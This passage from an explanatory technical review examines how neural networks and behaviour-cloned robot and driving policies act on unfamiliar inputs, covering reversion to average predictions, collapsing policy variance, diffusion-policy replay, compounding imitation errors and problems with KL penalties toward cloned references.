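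The theory covers the simpler case of deep ReLU networks without biases that separate two classes, labelled −1 and +1. These networks are homogeneous, so multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. The theory also replaces ordinary training with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work showed that gradient flow tends towards solutions that fit every training example by a sufficient margin while keeping the weights small. In deep and wide networks, such solutions have weight matrices close to rank one, so each layer passes on little more than a single direction.

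Theorem 4.1 then says that if unfamiliar inputs have, on average, only a small component ε along that direction in some layer, the size of the final output is at most proportional to ε plus a remainder. The remainder as stated in the theorem does not vanish in deeper networks, but the proof contains a tighter expression that does:

√(C^(2/L) · (L + 1)/L − 1)

Here L is the number of layers and C is a constant. With C = 1, the expression is 0.32 for ten layers and 0.10 for a hundred. The proof also assumes that training finds the smallest weights that achieve the margin, but the earlier work guarantees only that training reaches a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

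Kang and colleagues hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs miss the important direction, which the theorem does not show. Their reason is that training never optimises the network for such inputs.

The link between biases and reversion to the OCS also depends on the margin points, the training examples that the network classifies by the smallest margin, having roughly the same label proportions as the whole training set. In Proposition 4.2, a single bias is added to the output, and it is proportional to the sum of the margin points' labels. If 60% of all training labels are +1, the OCS for the exponential loss used in the theory is ½ ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.20, but the bias is zero if the margin points are evenly split between the classes.

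Other researchers have found parts of the same mechanism. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 produces smaller feature vectors for pictures of house numbers than for familiar images. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) studied image classifiers that learn groups of classes one after another. They found that the average feature vector of classes missing from the current training data was nearly at right angles to the directions that separate the current classes, so it contributed almost nothing to the choice between them.

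Lanzillotta and colleagues also prove that, late in training, weight decay shrinks this average vector by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the vector's length halves about every 14,000 steps. This result applies only to the average. Individual inputs can remain scattered around it, so some may still receive confident predictions.

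Attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of their input, may also produce a constant output. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that receive a whole table of labelled examples together with the case to classify. Attention gives each example a weight that depends on the new case. If the case is so unfamiliar that all the weights become nearly equal, the network averages over the whole table, and every such case gets the same prediction. The researchers call this an idealisation defensible only for a single attention layer, and they do not show that the constant equals the OCS.

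### Inputs that push predictions away from the average

Adversarial images are an exception. Kang and colleagues made them by changing the pixels of handwritten digits in the direction that most increased a classifier's loss. The altered digits were more out-of-distribution than the originals, but the classifier's predictions on them were further from the OCS. The altered digits also had larger feature vectors in every layer, probably because the changes had aligned the features more closely with the weights.

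A shift can have this effect without anyone designing it to. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces reverted towards the OCS when Kang and colleagues blurred the images. When they instead added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the feature vectors grew and the predicted ages rose. The researchers are not sure why, but suggest the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

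In this account, the effect of a shift depends on whether it weakens or strengthens the features a network relies on. Blur removes fine detail, while impulse noise adds something that resembles it. For a camera-based steering policy, fog might act like blur and bring the output closer to the average command. A bright seam in the road that looks like a lane marking could instead produce a strong steering command in the wrong direction.

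### How reversion fits with straight-line growth

A ReLU network can revert to an average prediction even though other theorems show that its output ends in a straight line. In the bias-free networks of Theorem 4.1, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies the output by t. If an unfamiliar input gives an output of 0.01, the same input scaled up a thousand times gives 10. Theorem 4.1 excludes such large inputs by limiting the length of the inputs to 1. It concerns inputs that point in an unfamiliar direction, whereas the straight-line theorems concern inputs that move ever further along a fixed direction.

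The number of dimensions also matters. Ziomek and colleagues relate the results of Kang and colleagues to their own analysis of infinitely wide ReLU networks. In very high dimensions, the weight K(x, xₙ) in Domingos's formula is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size, which make up much of the unfamiliar region. Correcting a training example then changes the output by nearly the same amount at all these inputs, so the network's predictions for them are similar. Most pairs of training inputs are also nearly at right angles, so the conditions for the runaway growth in Ziomek and colleagues' theorem are unlikely to hold.

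When a network has only one input, that input can leave the training range in only two directions, and the features that matter inside the range usually stay active outside it. In one-dimensional tests by Ziomek and colleagues, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data. A camera-based steering policy may therefore revert to an average command even if a policy that receives only the distance s from the lane centre extrapolates in a straight line.

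Rocha and colleagues add two further explanations, that softmax outputs cannot diverge and that normalisation layers keep activations within bounds. They conclude that divergence is a problem for networks with low-dimensional inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation. However, a bounded output need not be close to an average one, since a softmax classifier that gives one class a probability of nearly 1 is about as far from a uniform OCS as it can be.

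The same holds for a bounded activation function. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on a sine, and its output eventually levelled off outside the training range. However, its error there was larger than the error from predicting the OCS, which is zero for a sine over one full period.

Normalisation does not seem to be necessary for reversion either. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in the features of networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation. Normalisation also does not guarantee reversion. The bound that Ziomek and colleagues prove for layer normalisation grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so it allows outputs far from the average label. The number of dimensions and the type of shift therefore explain more of the difference than normalisation or bounded outputs do.

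Rocha and colleagues argue that reversion is in some respects more dangerous than divergence, because a plausible value in the middle of the range arouses less suspicion. An age estimate of 900 years for a badly blurred face is obviously wrong, but an estimate of 35 could be correct. The problem is more serious for a network trained with squared error, which outputs only the average, than for a Gaussian network, which also outputs a larger variance when it reverts and so can provide a warning.

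Divergence may still be worse where no one can intervene quickly, because a car that suddenly steers full right can crash before anyone reacts, even though the fault is obvious. But an average action is not necessarily safe. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average command steers the car straight into it.

### Evidence from language models and robot policies

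Kang and colleagues left imitation learning and reinforcement learning to future work. The later evidence on policies is mostly indirect, and some of it comes from language models. For a model trained with cross-entropy to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), the OCS is the frequency of each token in the training text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that a model's output moves closer to these frequencies as its confidence falls, and identified individual neurons that directly move the output towards or away from them. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a linear structure inside language models that adjusts how strongly token frequencies influence the prediction. Neither result is a direct test of unfamiliar inputs, because a model can also be unsure about familiar text, for instance when many words could come next.

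A more direct test suggests that fine-tuning can make a model fall back on the average over unfamiliar training examples instead of the average over all of them. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. In one version of the data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C. On new questions, the less familiar the topic, the closer the model's answers came to 50% B and 50% C. The average over all training examples would have included some A and D, so the model was falling back on the average over the unfamiliar ones, which was the best blind guess for those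 questions.

The same study tested policies trained by reinforcement learning. The model earned 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so guessing at random among four options earned an average of (2 − 3 × 3)/4 = −1.75 points. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0. In both cases it moved towards the choice with the highest average reward for someone who does not know the answer. These policies made only one decision per question, so the experiment does not show what happens when each action affects the next observation.

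Robot policies often fall back on a specific movement rather than an average. Vision-language-action models, for example, are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark that alters simulated robot tasks, describes one that was told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. With the bottle removed, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made almost the same movements as before when a meaningless string of letters replaced the instruction.

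Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six such models after swapping the requested object with another. Five almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. The researchers then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to the location from the scene's original task. The other three, including π0.5 in most attempts, went to where the newly requested object had stood in training.

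If the models had reverted to the OCS, their movements would have reflected the mix of actions across all tasks, regardless of the scene or instruction. Instead, they moved to a particular remembered place, which depended on the scene or the instruction. This does not refute Kang and colleagues' mechanism, which requires the features to weaken. Most of the image and the instruction were still familiar in these tests, so they could still produce strong features and a confident movement to the wrong place.

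## What cloned and pretrained policies do in unfamiliar states

In unfamiliar states, some robot models fail by reaching for a remembered place. A squashed Gaussian policy can instead produce a full-strength action with almost no spread. In either case, the action also determines the next state, so one bad output can lead to more.

### Full-strength actions with almost no spread

In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) show a typical squashed Gaussian policy collapsing to the limits of its action range away from the demonstrations. They attribute the collapse to the network's extrapolation and the tanh. The linear growth of the mean would suggest the same explanation.

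Suppose the car from the steering example has a second policy for its pedals. Its state s is how far the speed is below the limit, in units of 10 km/h, and its action runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The driver was cruising in all the recordings, so s stayed between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the trained network computes

μ(s) = 0.8s + 0.1 and σ(s) = exp(−0.5s − 1)

where both values apply before the tanh. At s = 1, the typical action is tanh(0.9), or 0.72, and σ is 0.22. About two thirds of draws give a throttle between 0.59 and 0.81. At s = 5, perhaps after a stop at a junction, the typical action is tanh(4.1), or 0.9995, and σ is only 0.03. Half throttle corresponds to a value of 0.55 before the tanh. This is 1.6 standard deviations from the mean at s = 1, but 118 standard deviations away at s = 5. The policy therefore gives nearly all its probability to full throttle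 in a situation that the driver never demonstrated.

A larger σ alone would not fix this. If σ were exp(0.5s − 2), it would still be 0.22 at s = 1 but would grow to 1.65 at s = 5. Even then, about 94% of draws would give a throttle above 0.9, because the mean is far along the flat part of the tanh curve. For the policy to become uninformative, its mean would also have to return towards zero.

In practice σ often shrinks. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) cloned a policy for a simulated robot hand that opens a door. They trained a network by maximum likelihood to output the mean and variance of a normal distribution over actions, then mapped the variance along the two directions in which the 39-dimensional states vary most. The variance was small on the demonstrations and close to zero almost everywhere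 else. Away from the demonstrations, it kept falling as training went on. A Gaussian process fitted to the same demonstrations had a small variance near them and a large one elsewhere.

Rudner and colleagues explain that maximum likelihood favors using the network's capacity to fit the demonstrations rather than to produce a large variance elsewhere. Domingos's formula suggests why training might even reduce the variance there. An expert's actions vary little in any given state, so most training examples push log σ down, and a step that lowers it in the recorded states can also lower it in distant ones.

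This seems to conflict with what Kang and colleagues found, which is that the predicted variance of image networks grew on unfamiliar inputs. The number of dimensions may again explain the difference, since a state has only 39 and a photograph has far more. The output for log σ may therefore keep falling instead of returning to the overall spread of the actions. Whether the variance rises or falls has to be checked for each policy, particularly if it will later set the strength of a KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

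### Policies that replay their demonstrations

Many recent robot policies, such as diffusion policies, do not output a mean and a variance. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise from them in steps, guided by the camera images, until a short sequence of actions remains. Such policies commonly have more than 100 million parameters and learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that these policies memorise the recorded action sequences and work much like a lookup table, replaying the sequence whose images most resemble the current ones.

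To test this, He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position. The positions were evenly spaced, except for an empty square in the middle of the workspace. They then put the cup between the recorded positions, moved it through the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. They also added unfamiliar objects to the scene and replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

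They compared each movement with the recordings using the score

S = 1 − d/D

where d is the average distance from the robot's movement to the closest recorded one, and D is the distance between the two closest recordings. An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. For example, if the two recordings are 10 cm apart and the robot stays 1 cm from one of them, the score is 0.9. The policy almost exactly reproduced a recording in every type of test. When the images were unfamiliar, it kept returning to the same one or two sequences.

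The score measures how closely a movement matches a recording, not whether the movement is useful. In five of the seven scenes with distractions, the policy replayed the recording that suited the cup's actual position, and in the other two it replayed a wrong one. The pictures of pets replaced only the fixed camera's view, so the camera on the robot's wrist may still have supplied useful information.

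A policy that replays recordings can pass on one side of an obstacle that an average action would hit. But it may also make a smooth, competent movement in the wrong place, which an observer could easily mistake for normal operation.

He and colleagues tested only small datasets, and they expect replay to matter less as datasets grow. In a toy experiment, they trained a large diffusion network on points from the outline of a star. With 20 points, the network reproduced those points, but with 100,000 it learned the outline.

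Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, object that a lookup table cannot explain success on tasks that need precision. They tested this on Tool-Hang, a simulated task in which a robot has to position a tool precisely. A policy that looked up the nearest recorded states succeeded in at most 12% of attempts, compared with 58% for a network trained by ordinary regression and 78% for a flow policy, which is closely related to a diffusion policy. The comparison does not directly test the memorisation account, because the lookup policy blended the actions of five neighbours instead of replaying one recording. However, the results make it unlikely that simple retrieval is enough for the hardest tasks.

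Pan and colleagues suggest instead that flow policies tend to produce plausible actions even in states they have not seen. They nudged a simulated robot off the demonstrated paths and looked up the expert's actions in the nearest recorded states. Then they measured how much of the policy's action could not be expressed as a combination of those expert actions. This remainder was smaller for flow policies than for regression policies, although the two had similar errors on held-out demonstrations, and Pan and colleagues do not know why.

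Their results also show that error on familiar states can be a poor measure of performance. One transformer-based flow policy succeeded in 6% of Tool-Hang attempts when it produced its action in one step and in 72% when it used three, but its error on held-out demonstrations barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.092.

### Perturbation tests of pretrained robot policies

Vision-language-action models start from a network pretrained on web images and text. Many also train on large collections of robot recordings before fine-tuning on specific tasks. This broader training might make fewer situations unfamiliar to them.

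*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, changing one aspect of each task at a time, such as the lighting or camera position. On the unchanged tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of attempts and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in 94.2%. The table shows their success rates after each type of change. It also includes the baseline model from *JevVLA* (2026), a more recent paper on adapting these policies.

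| Change | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0 (%) | Baseline in *JevVLA* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background textures | 92.4 | 78.5 | 88.9 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 85.6 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 79.7 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 82.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 72.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 65.0 |

All three models did worst when the arm started in a different pose. Unlike a new texture, a new starting pose changes the movement the arm has to make. Changing the camera viewpoint also hurt performance a great deal, but a second camera on the wrist helped. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8% of attempts from new viewpoints, compared with 59.7% for the version that had it.

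A high score can also mean that a model ignores the input that has changed. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success on one group of tasks stayed about the same. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often still performed the original task. Similarly, five of the ten models performed well with additional objects on the table, but performance dropped sharply when the researchers moved the target object.

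Models have improved since then. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, a model with a 96.75% success rate on the standard tasks, succeeded on 80.03% of the 10,030 altered tasks in LIBERO-Plus without additional training. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) adds a video memory to this kind of model and reports that success fell gradually from 90.5% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 56.3% at the hardest. It also notes that in the six categories that do not test language, the instruction ends with a stray label such as "table 1", so these tests alter the text slightly too.

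Other sets of changes still cause large drops. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) alters images, language, actions, the environment and the robot's readings of its own position. GR00T-N1.7's success rate fell from 95.0% to 57.4%, and CogACT's fell from 94.0% to 58.3%. Both models did best when the environment changed, succeeding in more than 70% of attempts. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports that π0 averaged 36.0% on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, which also swaps and replaces objects, compared with 88.5% on the standard tasks. These averages are hard to compare because each benchmark has a different mix of mild and severe changes.

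Pretrained models therefore generalise fairly well to new textures, lighting and wording, and to clutter that does not affect the task. It is less clear how much of this comes from pretraining, because the models also differ in cameras and architectures. Fei and colleagues credit varied training data and name π0 as one of the models that benefited, but π0 had the second-lowest success rate of the ten models from new starting poses.

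*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) suggests that the choice of inputs can matter more than pretraining. π0 failed every test at new heights and new horizontal positions when the robot's own position was an input. Without that input, it succeeded in 98.4% of the height tests and 58.4% of the horizontal ones. This is probably because a policy can use the robot's position to reproduce a fixed path through space, whereas wrist cameras show where the object is relative to the gripper. Two policy types without π0's broad pretraining improved similarly. A diffusion policy, for example, went from 0% on both kinds of test to 86.7% on height and 53.3% on horizontal position.

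More varied demonstrations can help too, if they vary the factor that changes at test time. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) trained diffusion policies on six simulated tasks and tested them with tables of different heights. Average success was 50% with ordinary training data, 73% with data that included different table heights, and 17% with data that varied the camera position instead.

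### How errors build up

A robot makes many decisions in each of these tests (LIBERO-Plus allows 220 to 520 steps per attempt), so a policy that is almost always right can still make a mistake. The outcome then depends on whether it can recover.

Ross and Bagnell derived a well-known bound for the case in which it cannot. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone departs from the expert's action in a state that the expert would visit. For simplicity, suppose this probability is the same at every step. If the first departure happens at step t, the worst outcome is that all T − t + 1 remaining steps cost 1. Summing over the possible times of the first departure gives an expected extra cost of at most

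ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, states the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + O(T²ε)

where J is the expected total cost, π is the clone and π* is the expert. A car that makes 20 decisions per second makes 1,200 in a minute. With ε = 0.0001, the bound allows an extra cost of about 72 in one minute, or 6% of the maximum. Over ten minutes it allows about 7,200 out of 12,000, or 60%. The drive is ten times as long, but the possible extra cost is a hundred times as large.

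A policy that can correct its mistakes does much better. If the car returns to familiar states within k steps of each mistake, the extra cost is at most about kεT, which grows only in proportion to T. With k = 20, or one second, the extra cost over a minute is 2.4 instead of 72.

In Kieto's experiment, a small network cloned from about 3.3 hours of simulated driving steered a car for hours without a collision, including on routes outside its training data. This is one author's observation rather than a controlled test. The car was alone on the road, and the simulator gave the network the exact position of the lane ahead. The training recordings also included some small corrections, because they began with the car up to 25 cm from its usual line and up to 3 degrees off its heading.

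### When the quadratic bound is too pessimistic, and when it is not pessimistic enough

The quadratic bound keeps ε fixed as the task gets longer, but longer demonstrations also contain more examples, which can reduce ε. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning can therefore avoid quadratic growth when the policy is trained with the log loss, which means maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions.

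A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and one of N candidate policies is identical to the expert. A candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction δ of all drives matches n recorded drives with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−δn). It follows that, with probability at least 1 − p, every candidate that matches all the recordings departs from the expert in at most a fraction

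ln(N/p)/n

of new drives. With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded drives and p = 0.01, this is 1.8%. The length of a drive does not appear in the formula. A departure can cost at most T, so the extra cost grows in proportion to T, not T². If the total cost of a drive has a fixed limit, the extra cost does not grow with T at all.

This argument requires the same set of candidate policies for drives of any length. If the policy could use a different rule at every step, the number of combinations would be Nᵀ, and its logarithm would again contain a factor of T. The argument also counts exact matches between actions, but a network that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the driver exactly, even if its error is tiny.

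Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that when actions are continuous, a clone's error during use can be larger than its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps, T. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and the physical system damps disturbances on its own. The result applies to smooth, deterministic policies that learn only from demonstrations with too little spread.

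The three-unit steering policy with c = 2 shows how small deviations can grow exponentially. It matches the driver in every recorded state, but beyond 0.6 metres its command is s − 1.2. Suppose a command a moves the car 0.1a metres sideways per step. The driver's rule then shrinks any offset by 10% per step, as long as the command is within its limit. But if a gust pushes the car past 1.2 metres, the cloned policy steers it further out, and its distance from the 1.2-metre mark grows by 10% per step. A car at 1.3 metres reaches almost 1.9 metres after 20 steps. At 2.2 metres the command reaches full right, and the car then moves outwards at a constant rate.

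Policies that produce actions in several steps may be less vulnerable. Simchowitz and colleagues describe how generative policies can avoid some of the worst cases, and Pan and colleagues relate their own finding about plausible actions to that work.

### Missing coverage without a neural network

Clones also fail under disturbances for reasons other than poor extrapolation. Watson and colleagues separated these from extrapolation by using small environments with a finite number of states. A policy can then store its action probabilities for each state in a table, with no network to extrapolate between states.

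One environment had a single starting state, a goal and a forbidden state with a large penalty. In calm conditions, the clone matched the expert's score of 1.237. When the researchers added a random disturbance, which they call wind, the expert scored 0.052 and the clone 0.002. The wind carried the clone into states with no demonstrations, where its table rows were empty, so it had no information about what to do.

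The starting states affect how much of an environment the demonstrations cover. Watson and colleagues also tested an environment with several goals, in which an attempt could begin in any state. Wind reduced both scores by a little over half, from 0.200 to 0.086 for the clone and from 0.266 to 0.123 for the expert, so it did not affect the clone disproportionately.

A better network architecture therefore cannot replace missing information about how to recover. Knowledge of the environment can supply that information without more demonstrations. In the environment with a single starting state, Watson and colleagues' method combined the same demonstrations with a known model of the calm environment and scored 0.044 in the wind, close to the expert.

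### Recording how to recover

The most direct remedy is to have the expert label the states that the clone reaches with the correct actions. DAgger (dataset aggregation) runs the clone, collects these labels, retrains the policy on the old and new examples together, and repeats. If the cloned car drifts to 0.9 metres, for example, the dataset gains the pair (0.9, −0.9). The training error is now measured on states that the policy actually visits. If the expert's corrections also make recovery quick, the extra cost grows in proportion to T.

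DAgger needs an expert during training who can judge the right action in situations the clone created. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, point out that collecting the expert's corrections takes a lot of work. The corrections can also be less consistent than the original demonstrations, which may make the policy less precise.

Another method, DART, adds noise while the expert demonstrates. A small push moves the car to 0.7 metres, the driver steers back, and the recording includes the recovery. The expert does not have to label the clone's mistakes afterwards, but someone has to choose pushes that resemble those mistakes.

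Noise helps only if the recorded action suits the disturbed state. Pan and colleagues added noise to the network's observations while keeping the original actions as targets. On Tool-Hang, the best success rate of one policy fell from 92% to 13%, and policies with two other architectures failed completely. They explain that similar observations could then have conflicting target actions. In the steering example, this would be like changing the car's recorded position from 0.2 metres to 0.4 while keeping the command for 0.2.

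### Staying close to the demonstrations

Sun and Song's Latent Policy Barrier leaves the cloned diffusion policy unchanged and corrects its actions during use. An encoder turns each camera image into a vector, and the method measures the distance from it to the nearest vector from the demonstrations. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a second network predicts where the planned actions will lead. The method then adjusts the policy's last denoising steps to bring the predicted state closer to the demonstrations.

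The second network learns from the demonstrations and from attempts by partly trained versions of the policy. Failed attempts are useful because they show what different actions do, even if the policy shouldn't imitate them. Training the policy to imitate all these attempts generally made it worse.

With a fifth of the usual demonstrations, the method raised the success rate from 27% to 39% on Tool-Hang and from 68% to 85% on a task in which two arms hand over a hammer. To check whether the additional data explained part of the improvement, Sun and Song retrained the policy on the demonstrations and the successful attempts. The retrained policy reached 79% on the handover task but only 29% on Tool-Hang. The method's advantage on Tool-Hang shrank as they used more of the original demonstrations.

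They also tested the method on real robots. One robot had to put a cup on a saucer, but its wrist camera initially showed neither object. The original policy kept moving in the wrong direction until a joint reached its limit. With the correction, the robot tilted the camera down, found the objects and completed the task. In a belt-assembly task, successes rose from 22 to 30 out of 40 attempts, though with so few attempts, chance could explain part of the difference. The correction works only for small, short-term deviations, and it needs access to the demonstrations.

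*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that uses the demonstrations at every step. The policy finds the recorded states closest to the current one. For each of these neighbours, a network receives the recorded state, the expert's action there and the difference between that state and the current one, and outputs an action. In the simplest version, the policy averages these actions.

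This approach uses no additional data, but it outperformed ordinary cloning on every reported task. Success rose from 47% to 72% on simulated block stacking, and from 44% to 92% over 50 trials on a real robot that screwed a leg into a table. Copying the nearest neighbour's action did not work nearly as well. On a simulated hopping robot, copying scored 712, ordinary cloning 2,314 and the new policy 3,546.

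Pfeifer and colleagues examined six pairs of attempts in which the ordinary clone failed and the new policy succeeded. When the two policies' rewards began to differ, the current state was less likely than 99% of the training states. But the differences between that state and its neighbours were within the normal range, so the network was still working with familiar inputs.

In the steering example, this can help only near the recorded states. At s = 0.55, the nearest recorded state might be 0.5, and neighbouring recordings are probably often 0.05 metres apart. At s = 3, the nearest recorded state is 2.5 metres away, which is larger than any difference in the training data, so the network's output is undefined again.

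## What goes wrong when reinforcement learning starts from a cloned policy

A cloned policy can rarely do better than its demonstrations, so engineers often continue training it with reinforcement learning. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow each action. Palenicek and colleagues point out that the critic starts with random weights, so the cloned policy does not maximize the critic's estimates. Training therefore quickly destroys what the policy learned from the expert, and many algorithms need millions of interactions to regain it.

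A common protection is to penalise the policy for moving away from the clone. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses this approach to improve large cloned policies. But the penalty applies in every state the policy visits, including those where the clone's output is undefined.

### Reward minus a penalty

Rudner and colleagues write the objective as the expected value of

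Σₖ γᵏ [r(sₖ, aₖ) − α · KL(π(· | sₖ) ‖ π₀(· | sₖ))]

Here r is the reward, π is the policy being trained, and π₀ is the reference policy, which is usually the cloned policy. The discount γ is a little below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The temperature α sets how strong the penalty is.

If π₀ is uniform over actions between −1 and 1, the KL divergence equals ln 2 minus the entropy of π, so penalising the divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy, as soft actor-critic does. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) shows that its convergence proof for KL-regularised learning becomes the proof for soft actor-critic when π₀ is uniform. A learner with this objective tries all actions about equally often until the critic's estimates favour some of them.

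Any other reference favours some actions from the start. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for a single decision with reward R:

π*(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/α)

In tasks with many steps, the critic's estimate Q(s, a) replaces R. Suppose the reference policy gives action A probability 0.99 and action B probability 0.01, but B earns 2 more units of reward. With α = 1, the best policy chooses B only 7% of the time, compared with 88% if the reference were uniform.

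If the expert chose A in this state, such caution makes sense, because the critic may be wrong about B. But the formula works the same way in a state that no one demonstrated, where the 0.99 may come only from the clone's architecture and initial weights.

### When the clone is too certain

When both policies are normal distributions, a difference between their means adds (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²) to the KL divergence, where μ is the learner's mean and μ₀ and σ₀² are the reference's mean and variance. In the pedal example, the clone's σ₀ fell from 0.22 at s = 1, the edge of the recordings, to 0.03 at s = 5. If the learner's mean differs from the clone's by 0.5, this term is about 2.5 at s = 1 and about 137 at s = 5. The penalty is therefore about 55 times larger in a state that the recordings don't cover.

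Proposition 1 by Rudner and colleagues concerns the gradient that updates the policy. The policy turns random noise into an action a, and the gradient passes back through that action to the policy's weights. The reference policy contributes the term

−α · ∇ₐ log π₀(a | s) = α(a − μ₀)/σ₀²

For a fixed distance between a and μ₀, this term grows as 1/σ₀², so halving the reference's standard deviation quadruples it. As the variance approaches zero, the gradient grows without limit if the action depends on the weights. With α = 1 and a distance of 0.5, the term is about 10 at s = 1 and about 548 at s = 5. Rudner and colleagues found similar growth in the critic's gradients, since the critic's estimates include the penalty.

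When the gradient towards the clone is large, the reward changes the policy little. Suppose α = 0.1 and the critic's estimate rises by 1 for each unit decrease in the value before the tanh, so less throttle scores higher. By the formula for the best policy, the mean then falls by σ₀²/α. At s = 1 it falls by 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.4, and the typical throttle drops from 0.72 to 0.38. At s = 5 it falls only from 4.1 to 4.09, which is still full throttle.

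Lowering α everywhere is not a good solution. Moving the mean by 0.5 at s = 5 would require an α of about 0.0018, but the same critic would then move the mean by 27 at s = 1, where the driver's example is useful. Palenicek and colleagues also argue that, for cloned references in general, a weaker penalty allows more improvement in unfamiliar states but makes the learner more likely to forget the expert's behaviour.

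### A test with fixed variances

Small variances might occur in policies that are bad for other reasons. To isolate the effect of variance, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy whose mean actions reached 60% of optimal performance on simulated walking and running tasks, kept those means, and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state.

As the variance fell, the KL penalty and the gradients grew sharply. Training became unstable, and the learner's returns stayed low or collapsed. At variances below 0.001, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent. For comparison, the pedal policy's variance at s = 5 is about 0.0009.

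Since the means were the same in all runs, the variance must have caused the difference. However, within each run the variance was the same in familiar and unfamiliar states, so the test shows what a small variance does to learning, but not how much of the damage comes from states outside the demonstrations.

### Why a minimum variance is not enough

Setting a minimum on the reference variance keeps the gradients finite, but the penalty still draws the learner towards the reference's mean, however bad that mean is. With a minimum variance of 0.01 and the same critic as before, the pedal policy's mean at s = 5 could move only from 4.1 to 4.0. Moving it to half throttle would take a variance of about 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6. A minimum that high would lose the expert's precision near the demonstrations, so the variance has to be low there and rise in unfamiliar states.

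Rudner and colleagues tested this on the door-opening task with the simulated hand. All the reference policies had the same mean, which on its own opened the door in about 80% of attempts, and differed only in how they computed the variance. With variances from neural networks, the trained policies succeeded in at most 20% of attempts and later got worse, even though the researchers had kept the variance of the likelihood-trained and ensemble references above about 0.01. With the variance of a Gaussian process, which rises away from the demonstrations, the trained policies succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts.

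Other changes to the reference also did not solve the problem. Rewarding entropy during cloning raised the variance somewhat, but the variance remained higher near the demonstrations than elsewhere. Penalising large weights did not correct this either, and a strong penalty made the variance fit the data poorly. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, so its gradient grows only as 1/σ₀, which would be 33 at s = 5 instead of 548. With a Laplace reference, the learner did slightly better in one walking task than it did without demonstrations, but it learned nothing useful in the two hand tasks.

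These failures can occur despite a guarantee that Palenicek and colleagues quote. Their Lemma 1 states that the best policy under the penalty has at least as high an average critic estimate as the reference in every state. The guarantee applies to the exact solution, which gradient steps may never reach, and it concerns the critic's estimates, which may differ from the real reward. It also sets no minimum on the improvement, so the pedal policy satisfies it at s = 5 by moving its mean from 4.1 to 4.09.

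### The critic's undefined values

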